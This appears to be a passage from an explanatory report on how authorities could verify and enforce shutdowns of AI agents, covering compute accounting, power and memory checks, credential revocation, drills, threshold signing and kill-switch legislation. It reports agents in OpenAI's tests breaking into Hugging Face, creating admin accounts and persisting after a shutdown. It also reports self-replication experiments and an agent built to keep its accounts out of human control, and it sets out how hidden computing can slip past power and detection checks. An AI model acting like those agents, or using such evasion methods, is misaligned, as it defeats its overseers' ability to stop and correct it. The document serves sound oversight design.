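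A quote shows that one enclave started. Other programs can run without ever requesting a quote, so the absence of other quotes does not show that nothing else started. Attesting one deployment does not monitor the whole chip, which Gloria Z calls a "gaping hole" in plans to verify AI agreements.

To conclude that nothing else is running, the authority would need a complete list of chips and a complete account of what each one did. Gloria Z describes completeness as an upper limit on the computing that an operator's declarations leave out. This undeclared computing includes work on unrecorded chips and work that known chips do for part of their time.

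### Counting the computing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do and outsiders check the entries. The operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Small gaps add up quickly. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 1 percent of that capacity is unexplained, the hidden work amounts to

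10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and takes the figure of 10²⁴ operations from the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

Finding one agent is harder than finding a training run of that size. Asad and Grunseid served a large model on eight GPUs, which would be 0.08 percent of this data centre. An accounting method that could rule out hidden use of 1 percent of the data centre could still miss 12 eight-GPU machines.

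A verifier can test the registry by choosing declared jobs at random and running them again. If 1 percent of the entries are false, rerunning 300 jobs will expose at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If only 0.08 percent of the reported jobs are false, the same 300 reruns have a 21 percent chance of catching one, and the verifier would need about 3,700 to reach 95 percent. If the operator instead slightly exaggerated the computation used by every job, the verifier would have to measure each job's actual use to within a tenth of a percent. The reruns also need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the operator's models and data.

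### Power as a check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server and protecting it with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The host's software cannot change the meter's readings. But the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit under an innocent-looking meter reading. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, and the time available on the machine, their limit is

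hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that each declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might need. Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and needs 1.0 to 1.3 picojoules per operation, while hidden work needs 0.6. An operator who does the declared work as cheaply as possible can then hide

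0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 25 percent of capacity

For NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. It is a cautious upper limit because it combines the worst value of each quantity, even if no real program could reach them all at once. But a schedule the researchers designed to match the expected energy still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

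Under the tightest restrictions they considered, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the 10,000 GPUs above, the operator could perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 20 days, or run more than 70 machines like Asad and Grunseid's.

The pattern of current a GPU draws may reveal more than the total energy it uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and trained a detector only on declared work (idle time and ordinary use of a model). The detector flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

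In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so even this figure is useful. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. But the rate is based on only one false alarm, too few for a good estimate, and the test used a small model with 168 million parameters.

The detector also depends on clean recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. It still flagged ordinary training, so testing it on ordinary training did not reveal the problem.

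A hidden agent mostly runs a model rather than training one, so the current it draws may look just like that of declared use. The method is more promising after a shutdown, when the GPU should be idle. Kimpson did not test a detector trained only on idle time, but one trained only on text generation raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time. Idle time and text generation are therefore easy to tell apart, at least on that GPU.

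### Network and memory checks

Network meters can reveal someone copying a model, but they are poor at detecting a running agent. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, uses roughly one three-millionth of a 10-gigabit link. Copying the 229-gigabyte model from the earlier examples at full speed takes about three minutes and would be easy to notice. But an operator who spread the transfer over 30 days would need only 0.7 megabits per second, less than 0.01 percent of the link.

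The traffic's destinations are more informative than its volume. A connection from an unknown server to the company's code repository is worth investigating even if it carries little data.

A verifier can look for the model itself by checking a GPU's memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier places a large block of data in a GPU's memory and times the GPU's response to a challenge that uses the data. On an H100, a 72-billion-parameter model left too little room, so part of the block ended up in the server's slower main memory and the response took visibly longer. An operator could pass the test by keeping the block in GPU memory, but the model would then run much more slowly.

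This test is looser than Perito and Tsudik's proof of erasure because it measures a delay instead of counting bits. It should work best on a GPU that is supposed to be empty, since the verifier can fill almost all the memory without disturbing honest work. If the verifier fills only a small block, a small model might fit in the remaining memory. The verifier also has to know which GPU replied, or the host could pass the challenge to an idle one.

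All these checks work only on hardware that the authority knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared clusters as a separate problem, and a copy might not need a cluster. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported experiments with models on cheap household devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each together ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-token command would take more than four minutes.

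The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's warning that models able to copy themselves between such devices would be hard to shut down because there is no central switch-off point. Tom's Hardware points out that no small model completed the whole process in these tests, even under simplified conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that if one did, stopping it would require disabling every copy.

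### How far a real stop had to reach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to stop the agents and controlled the machines they ran on, which is the easiest case for a stopping authority.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

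According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of 20 July its staff terminated six groups of containers created by the agents, disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up. Outside OpenAI's systems, the agents had used an account at a storage service, a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not replace those credentials itself, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them by the time OpenAI got in touch.

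By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, staff shut down another saved version from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. So a cooperative company with full access to its own records missed a running version for six days after the reported shutdown.

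The records can have gaps. METR says that a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity was missing from its data. A search can also miss records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents involving its own models and found three, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A report that no copies remain should list the machines, accounts and dates that the search covered.

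### Revoking credentials along a chain

Suppose the maintenance agent gives the contractor's agent a token for the code repository, and the contractor's agent gives a testing program a token of its own. Whether revoking the first token stops the testing program depends on how the repository checks the second.

If the repository checks the whole chain with the issuer at every login, revoking the first token blocks the holders of all tokens below it at their next login. If the repository instead verifies signed tokens without contacting the issuer, the testing program can continue until its token expires.

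Expiry dates help only if no token can outlast the one it came from:

expiry of new token ≤ expiry of parent token

Suppose every token lasts 60 seconds but this rule is missing. Each holder can issue a fresh token just before its own expires, so a chain of three can keep working for 180 seconds after the authority stops renewing the first. Two agents could keep issuing tokens to each other indefinitely. With the rule, every token in the chain expires within the original 60 seconds.

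*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems for identifying agents and managing their access, including OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. It argues that current protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. During a shutdown, the company might therefore know which token the contractor's agent holds but not whom to call.

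The guard can reduce this problem if the agent has to delegate through it. It would issue each delegate's credentials and record the task, the expiry date and a person to contact. But the guard has no record of a task that the agent delegates by ordinary email. The contractor's agent publishes releases with its own login. The repository could require each of these releases to name the task that authorised it, and refuse the release if the company has cancelled that task.

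Services should keep recording attempts to use revoked tokens. When the agent's nightly script tries to log in, the repository refuses and records the address of the build server running the script. A request to the key broker for the agent's old key shows that someone is trying to restart the agent. The authority has to watch for longer than the longest interval between jobs, because a week without refused logins doesn't rule out a script that runs once a month.

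### Drills

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. An authority should test its shutdown system before an emergency, using a harmless agent with the same kinds of access as the real one. The table uses the earlier example of a 60-second lease, renewed every 20 seconds, with one second for shutdown. It applies only if the repository requires a current certificate for each signature.

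| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop drill | Stop renewing the lease and revoke the agent's tokens, without warning the host | The repository accepts no change after 61 seconds, and every service refuses the revoked tokens | That work needing no signature or token has stopped |
| Lost network | Disconnect the guard for 30 seconds, then for 10 minutes | It keeps signing through the short break, and in the long one stops within 61 seconds of the last approval and completes its shutdown routine | That the lease would expire on time if the host attacked the clock |
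| Restored backup | Restore last week's disk and restart the agent | The guard starts without a lease, rejects the old payment total, and cannot get the agent's keys from the broker | That no other backup contains an unencrypted key or token |
| Cloned machine | Start a second copy of the approved virtual machine while the first is running | The authority refuses it a lease, and the two together cannot exceed one agent's payment limit | That no copy is running without asking for a lease |
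| Expired firmware | Raise the minimum version above that of one test machine | That machine's next renewal fails, the broker refuses it keys, and updated machines keep working | That other machines report their versions truthfully, or that the new firmware has no flaws |

The testers should take the times from the receiving services, because a hostile host could falsify its own logs. They also need to confirm that the agent was working just before each stop drill. Otherwise, an agent that had already crashed would appear to pass.

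To test the search for survivors, the authority can have a separate team hide harmless ones across the company's systems, for example 20 copies, scheduled jobs and delegated tokens in total, and keep the list from the searchers. Missing even one would show that the search is incomplete. Finding all 20 would be encouraging, but a search that finds only 86 percent of such survivors would still do so about one time in 20. The result also applies only to the kinds of survivor the team thought to plant, in places it could reach.

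## Choosing who may stop the agent and who may restart it

A guard in an enclave checks who signed an approval, but not whether the signer had a good reason. Whoever holds the approval keys therefore controls the agent, and the hardware makes that control hard for anyone else to undo. Even inside one company, choosing the key holder can be awkward. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should use the kill switch when AI is built into business software.

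### One signer, two or five

If only the operator signs renewals, the operator can stop its own agent by refusing to sign, even when the agent has taken over a server. This is enough for a laboratory controlling its own agents, but it doesn't let a regulator stop an agent, because an operator who wants the agent to run will keep signing.

Renewal could instead require signatures from both the operator and an outside body, so either could stop the agent by refusing to sign. This works only if the outside body is willing to refuse. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Experts advising the state suggested that officials, not the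 companies, might assign auditors their work.

A threshold rule spreads the decision further. For example, the guard might extend its lease only when three of five key holders have signed. The guard keeps all five public keys in its measured configuration and counts valid signatures from different holders on the same nonce. If it accepted signatures on different nonces, the host could combine approvals from three holders who had never agreed at the same time.

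Three refusals leave at most two signatures, so the agent stops. Renewal also fails by accident if three or more holders are unreachable. If each is independently unreachable 10 percent of the time, the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.86 percent of rounds. The table compares this with other rules. Its last column assumes that a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each key.

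| Who must sign a renewal | Refusals that stop the agent | Renewal fails by accident | Thief gets enough keys to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| The operator and an outside body | 1 | 19% | 1% |
| Any 3 of 5 holders | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Any 4 of 5 holders | 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

The 3-of-5 rule handles both kinds of failure better than the two-signer rule, but no holder can stop the agent alone. A holder who notices a problem has to persuade two others to stop signing, and the lease starts to run out only when all three have stopped.

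The lease will usually cover an accidental failure of a few seconds, but if holders tend to be unreachable for hours at a time, the agent will be stopped for about 0.86 percent of the year, or 75 hours. The holders' outages may also not be independent. If three of them run their signing services at the same cloud provider, and the provider is down an extra 1 percent of the time, the failure rate rises to about 1.8 percent.

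Nobody can approve a renewal by hand every 20 seconds, so each holder would run a program that signs until told to stop. The program would keep approving renewals even if the holder were asleep or had lost interest. It could require the holder to confirm once a day, although people may start confirming out of habit.

Holders can also share control of the key to a model's weights, using a method called Shamir secret sharing. The model's owner treats the key K as a number, picks two random numbers a and b, and calculates

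f(x) = K + ax + bx²

with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each holder receives the value of f at a different point. Any three values determine the curve and therefore K, while two reveal nothing about it. But somebody has to put the shares together, and whoever does so has the whole key. The holders should send their shares only to an enclave whose quote they have checked. Separate signatures on a renewal avoid this problem because nobody ever combines the keys.

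### Restarting after a stop

Suppose three holders refuse to renew the maintenance agent's lease, and it stops. If the renewal rule also governed restarts, the agent would resume as soon as one of the three changed their mind, even if the other two still thought it was dangerous. It would also resume if one holder's signing program crashed and reverted to signing by default.

A deliberate stop therefore needs a separate rule. The holders could record the stop and require four signatures to restart the agent while the record stands, which would let any two of them keep it off. An attempt to collect four signatures fails by accident 8.1 percent of the time. That rate would be too high for renewals every 20 seconds, but it only delays a restart, since the holders can try again an hour later. They should keep the record themselves, because a host could roll back a copy stored on its own disk.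 After an ordinary network failure, with no stop on record, three signatures would still be enough.

The restart is also the best time to ask what went wrong. If the guard erased its signing key, the new guard has a new public key that the holders must accept anyway. Before accepting it, they can require that the software be corrected, the old credentials replaced, and the search for copies finished. They should be careful with the agent's saved memory, because if a malicious email hijacked the agent, the email's text may still be there and the agent could read it again after the restart.

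An operator that loses money every hour the agent is stopped has a reason to restart it too early, while an outside body may have little reason to restart it at all. Under a four-signature rule, the operator cannot restart the agent without the other signers, but they can all at least agree beforehand on what evidence they would need to approve a restart.

### When the stop itself does the damage

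A lease makes it easier for an attacker to stop an agent than to keep it running against the key holders' wishes. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the attacker must steal or extort three approval keys to keep it running, but can stop it without any keys by flooding three signing services with traffic or cutting the data centre's network connection. That imbalance is usually preferable for an agent that edits code, but it may not be for one that runs a hospital's dispatch system.

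A government could use the law to compel the holders. If all five are in one country, the threshold gives no protection against that country's government. If no country has more than two, no government can force a renewal or a stop by compelling the holders in its own territory. This also prevents a government from stopping the agent on its own when it has good reasons to.

An order to stop an AI system can cut off more users than it targets. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's two most powerful models. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the government told Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could not separate US users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning. They were unlikely to be compensated because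 Anthropic's standard terms disclaim liability for such suspensions.

Losses like these can occur without an attack or a mistake. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to register new clients. The firm might tolerate a few days without it, but not months. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that triggering a switch too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm.

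The usual reply is to build several smaller stops. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, argues that the government had to improvise in June with a trade rule that offered nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". A guard can offer intermediate steps if it has a separate key or credential for each power. The holders could withdraw the maintenance agent's right to publish software but let it keep reading bug reports, or limit it to one signature an hour. These steps have to exist before the emergency. When Anthropic received an order that covered only some users, it carried out a complete shutdown because its systems could not tell those users from the others.

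If an agent can empty an account in a minute, pausing everything first and then restoring its powers one by one is safer than starting with the mildest step and waiting to see whether it works. A threshold scheme could let any single holder call a one-hour pause, which would lapse unless two others supported it. The holder should send the pause order to the other holders' signing programs, because the host could block an order sent to the guard. Limiting each holder to one pause a day would keep a hostile holder from stopping the agent indefinitely.

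Other services that depend on an agent need a fallback, as the factory's cooling system does. The fallback must not use the suspended provider, and an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that caused the stop. Few companies seem ready for this. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 percent lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. A company that has never tried to stop its agent is unlikely to know which other services would stop too.

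### NVIDIA's case against switches in chips

NVIDIA made the best-known case against building a stop into the chip itself. In the summer of 2025, US lawmakers were considering a bill to make exported AI chips verify their location, and China's internet regulator had just summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in August with a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

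Reber argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw, outside the owner's control and open to any hacker who found it. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with built-in official access, in which researchers found security weaknesses. He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. NVIDIA's later product, Sentry, fits this distinction because the data centre's operator sets the rules.

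Supporters of controls on chips had already answered part of Reber's objection. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argued that such controls need no secret access and no spying on users. A chip can require licences openly, and a circuit that only checks signatures contains no secret worth stealing. Forzani's switch is more exposed to the objection because it keeps a secret key on the chip.

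Even if the design is published, every chip still depends on one licensing authority. Requiring signatures from a threshold number of keyholders would make it harder to steal enough keys to unlock the chips, or to disable enough signing services to stop them. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in reassuring foreign buyers, and its customers already depend on the key that signs the H100's firmware. However, an owner can decline a firmware update and would need the next licence to keep using the chip.

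### Agents that nobody can take over

Some developers use the same hardware to keep an agent's accounts out of human control. In October 2024 the AI company Nous Research and developers from Flashbots, a blockchain research company, ran an experiment called TEE_HEE. They put an agent's control program in an Intel TDX enclave and gave it a Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Inside the enclave, the program changed the passwords of the Twitter account and its email account and generated the wallet's private key. Outsiders could check the attestation quote and the published code for evidence that no person had kept a copy of these secrets.

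The developers wanted to show that the agent itself, not a person posing as one, wrote its posts and controlled its money. The design leaves no one with the authority to stop the agent. The guard still protects the keys from the host and the public, but it does not require anyone's approval.

The host can still stop the enclave by cutting the power, refusing it processor time or discarding its network traffic. If the wallet's key exists only in the enclave's memory, the money is then lost for good, and nobody can restart the agent with the same wallet. The host cannot easily take over the account or spend the money, except through the physical and software attacks that work on any enclave.

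Other companies can block some of what such an agent does. The social network can suspend its account, and if the model runs elsewhere, the model's provider can refuse its requests. But a public blockchain has no administrator who can reject one user's valid signatures. An agent with money could also pay for servers at several companies and copy its keys between enclaves on them. The authority would then have to persuade every host to shut the agent down.

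TEE_HEE was less independent than this, because its developers programmed the enclave to release the account's credentials after a set time that nobody could extend. Developers of similar agents could choose a gentler version, in which the agent controls its account from day to day but a set number of outsiders, acting together, can decline to extend that control.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to at least one identified legal person. If most services admitted only registered agents, a self-owning agent could work only with the few that did not check.

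### What the law requires

Neither the main US bill nor the EU's AI Act requires hardware to enforce a stop. Published accounts of the other measures mention no such requirement.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in its sponsor's draft of 13 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules and would have to consider graded measures, such as slowing a system or switching to a backup or earlier version.

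Once the Secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred, the bill would work as follows:

1. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
2. The company preserves the model's weights and records, warns users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, transmitted data, an inspection or other forensic review.
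4. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

Refusing an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from the system would take in more than the fine each day, so the fine alone might not make the largest developers comply. DW points out that the bill would still depend on the cooperation of private companies. An attested guard could supply some of the evidence for step 3, but the draft does not mention one. The draft also has no procedure for restarting a system, although a restart would remain possible because the weights must be preserved.

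The bill's definitions might not cover the kind of incident that made the bill topical. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers companies that offer the system to third parties. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own tests, and IT Brew describes the model as internal. OpenAI could argue that an escape from a test is part of the test. The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and an escaped agent has left that environment.

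The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In November 2026, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals.

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the kill switch with developers. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass it in the Senate on 16 September by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection prevented passage by unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. ITPro reports that Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September.

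The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. ITPro reports that the bill was introduced on 15 September, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it the next day as announced but not introduced. Neither article reports a vote.

On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that asked for recommendations by 16 November but did not require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order asked for advice on a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would keep verifying, and on counting losses of control like the Hugging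 Face attack as critical incidents. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

The resulting report recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, and that a developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Read literally, that is a weak test for a restart, because a stopped agent may pose no imminent danger even if the fault that made it dangerous remains. The state would investigate after each order, and it would be safer to finish that investigation before lifting the order.

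These recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The article is already law, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This is close to the fallback described above, but the people using the system control the button, and the article does not say how to stop the system if the operator refuses to press it. The maintenance agent might not count as high-risk. Article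 14 also requires two people to confirm matches made by certain biometric identification systems, but it has no such rule for stopping or restarting a system.

According to Mondaq, a British member of Parliament has proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of a compromised AI system or of the data centre running it. This proposal comes closest to hardware control, but it would only give the government authority over the data centre's operator, with no technical means of stopping an operator who disobeyed.

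Existing law may already require companies to have a way to stop their agents. Blycha and colleagues argue that, under negligence law, a responsible director could not deploy an unpredictable agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. California brought part of this question to court on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.
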